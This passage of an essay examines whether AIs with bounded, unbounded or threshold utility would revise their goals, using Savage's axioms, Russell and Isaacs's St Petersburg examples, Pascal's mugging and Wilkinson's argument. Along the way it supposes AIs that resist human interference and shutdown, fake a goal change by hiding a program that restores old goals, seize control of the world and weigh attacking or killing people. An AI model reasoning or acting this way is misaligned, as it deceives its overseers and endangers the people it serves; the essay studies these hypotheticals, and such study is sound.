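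An AI could accept this and still reject the conclusion, because it need not accept Savage's axioms as they stand. *Utility need not be bounded* grants that the theorem follows from those axioms, but proposes new ones that keep Savage's method and allow unbounded utility. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, also shows how to avoid requiring bounded utility, using a condition on how an agent values gambles when their extreme outcomes are cut off.

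The other standard axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, allow utility to be unbounded. But *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that their theorem does not prove that an agent must maximize expected utility when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes. Savage's theorem therefore gives an AI with unbounded utility less reason to change its utility function than it first seems to. The AI can keep that function if it finds some other acceptable way to handle gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

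### A wasted trip to Long Beach

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue that such an AI would run into problems however it handled them. Their example is Lin, who values every dollar equally and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game. Someone in Long Beach offers Lin $100 and a ticket to an identical game, played with a different coin, in exchange for Lin's ticket. Lin sets out for Long Beach because the round trip costs only $50.

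On the doorstep, Lin learns that the other ticket has paid $16. She values her own ticket more than any finite sum, including $116, so she goes home with the ticket she started with and $50 less. The same would have happened if the other ticket had paid a trillion dollars. Lin could have known before she left that she would change her mind as soon as she heard the result, whatever it was.

Lin would still lose money if she looked ahead. In another version of the story, the ticket's owner is coming to tell her how her own game turned out and then offer a swap that would cost her $100. She knows that any result will disappoint her and that she will pay for the swap, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have gone and refused to trade.

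Lin violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle, Russell and Isaacs's extension of Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Suppose an agent would consider one option at least as good as another whatever the answer to some question, and strictly better for at least one answer that might be true. Under both principles, it should prefer that option before it knows the answer. Savage's version covers questions with finitely many possible answers, and Russell and Isaacs extend it to infinitely many. Lin prefers her own ticket given any result for the other, and prefers the other given any result for her own. To satisfy the principle, she would have to prefer each ticket to the other overall, which is impossible.

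She could make a plan and stick to it, but Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up on decision theory for every choice except one. Or she could treat her later self as another person, whose choices she is not responsible for. They reply that this would equally undermine the usual argument for Savage's finite principle. An AI that defended its threshold against Kosonen in either way could hardly object if an unbounded AI did the same.

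The extended principle rules out some forms of fanaticism, but not all. Bounded utility satisfies it, and so do some stranger preferences. In one of Russell and Isaacs's examples, Maggie wants to visit an aquarium or a park, and she prefers any increase in her chance of seeing the aquarium, however slight, to any chance of the park. Her preferences don't cause Lin's kind of trouble. But an AI that ranked keeping control the way Maggie ranks the aquarium would be extremely dangerous. It would sacrifice everything else it valued to reduce the chance of human interference by one part in a billion, or even one part in 10¹⁰⁰.

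Russell and Isaacs end with doubts about their own principle. They consider Methuselah, who would give up a certain dollar for any chance above zero of living longer, if it offered enough extra years. Nothing seems wrong with his preferences, but they lead to the same trouble as Lin's, and Russell and Isaacs are not sure what to think. His case gives an AI with unbounded utility at least a respectable reason not to change its utility function.

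Even if the AI recognized the problem, it might be unable to solve it by its own standards, because a bounded successor would turn down gambles that the present AI considers enormously valuable.

### Changing goals because others are watching

An AI could have a reason to change its goals, even judging by its old ones, if the change affects how other agents treat it. In Omohundro's example, an AI makes itself want revenge, even at great loss to itself, and lets its enemies know. They may then leave it alone, which helps it achieve its original goals.

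Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might protect itself from Pascal's mugging by changing its utility function. They imagine a mugger who claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to destroy every paperclip in it. A paperclip maximizer might give in even if it thought the threat had only one chance in 10¹² of being real. It could prevent this by revising the function so that giving in no longer maximized its utility.

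Refusing a mugger who might be telling the truth is a mistake by the AI's old standard, though, so the change makes sense only if it discourages people from attempting such muggings. It would not help with unlikely possibilities that involve no mugger, such as a tiny chance that unknown physics allows unlimited computation, because there is no one to deter. It also would not remove the threat from people who wanted to switch the AI off and were not asking for anything.

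The AI would also have to define which threats it meant to resist. Miller and colleagues point out that a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95 is, in a sense, making a threat. An AI that refused every such demand could not trade.

They think an AI would usually change its utility function only if it expected to do better by its old standard, it cared how others would treat it, and others could see at least part of the change. An AI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably not care how others treated it, so they expect it to keep its original goals.

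The change might come earlier, while people could still switch the AI off. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer that wants to promise its programmers it will look after them. It realizes that it would break the promise once it was safe, and that the programmers know this. So it actually changes its goals to include what they want, and later adds the flourishing of humanity. By the time it can impose its will on everyone, it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips.

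The story depends on the change being real. Miller and colleagues note that the AI would serve its old goals even better if it could fool people, for example by hiding a program that would later restore those goals. They also suggest that an AI that expected to meet equals from elsewhere in the universe might consider what those equals would infer about its values from how it had treated life on Earth. That could give even an AI in full control a reason to spare people, but only if it thought such a meeting likely enough to outweigh the threat people posed.

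### Judgements that learning more would overturn

Wilkinson's argument gives AIs that reject fanaticism a reason to reconsider. Suppose an AI would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of any number of galaxies. It values the same things wherever and whenever they exist. It is very unsure how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilization produced, and it cannot change that amount.

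If the AI's uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the gamble stochastically dominates the certain galaxy once the ancient value is counted, as in Tarsney's proposal. The AI must then prefer the gamble. With these figures, its uncertainty would have to span at least a few billion galaxies' worth of value.

Now suppose the AI could spend years on archaeology and find out exactly how much value the Indus Valley produced. Whatever it found, it would then be adding the same known amount to both options, so it would go back to preferring the certain galaxy. The AI therefore knows in advance what it would conclude, but it cannot adopt that conclusion until it has done the research. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational, and more absurd than fanaticism.

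An AI with bounded utility can escape the argument, which assumes that adding the same known amount to both options never changes which is better. For such an AI, it can. Some discoveries would lead the AI to prefer the gamble and others the certain galaxy, so it could not predict its final judgement. Wilkinson would object that events thousands of years ago should not affect its choice. That objection would not apply to an AI that valued only what it controlled, because it would place no value on what happened in the Indus Valley.

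Russell replies that the general principle behind Wilkinson's argument is inconsistent with fanaticism. Lin's case illustrates the conflict. She knows she will prefer her own ticket once she learns what the other one paid, but she sets out to swap it anyway. If it is irrational to hold a judgement that you know you would drop if you learned more, then Lin is irrational too, and an unbounded AI is in her position. Russell finds that a restricted version of the principle can still support fanaticism when combined with stronger assumptions. But he does not find the argument persuasive and says he does not know whether fanaticism is true.

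### Which features would last

On rationality alone, bounded utility is the best of the three options. An AI that maximizes it satisfies Independence and the Countable Sure Thing Principle, so neither Kosonen's trader nor Lin's could exploit it. Its weakness is that its choices can depend on scale and on distant facts, but that is a much more serious objection to a theory of morality than to a machine's preferences. Unbounded utility is consistent as long as every gamble has finitely many outcomes, but it runs into trouble when gambles have infinitely many. A threshold is the worst option, because its problems arise in finite cases that the AI could actually face.

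A real system might not change in that order. An AI in control of the world would have few trading partners and might never meet one able to exploit its threshold. If it thought the chance of meeting such a trader was below the threshold, it would ignore that possibility too. It would be more likely to notice losses from its own repeated shortcuts, such as skipped inspections, and it could prevent those losses by adding up the risks while keeping the threshold. An accidental threshold would probably disappear sooner. If an AI missed a threat only because it rounded small numbers to zero, fixing the arithmetic would help it achieve its goals.

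Lin's problem might have even less effect in practice. Nobody can build a true St Petersburg game in a finite universe, and an AI could run for a very long time with preferences that would conflict only if it played one. But the AI could not dismiss the problem completely if it thought its understanding of physics might be wrong.

Whether the AI kept a ceiling on its utility would depend more on its training than on argument. It would have reason to defend a ceiling that was part of what it wanted, but no theorem about rational preferences would require it to keep one that was a habit or covered only some of its goals. A trained system also might not reflect in this orderly way, since it might have no explicit utility function to consult.

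An AI that had not finished reflecting would have a reason to wait before killing anyone, because it might discover that it had misunderstood its own goals. An AI that is unsure whether its attack is safe has a similar reason to wait.
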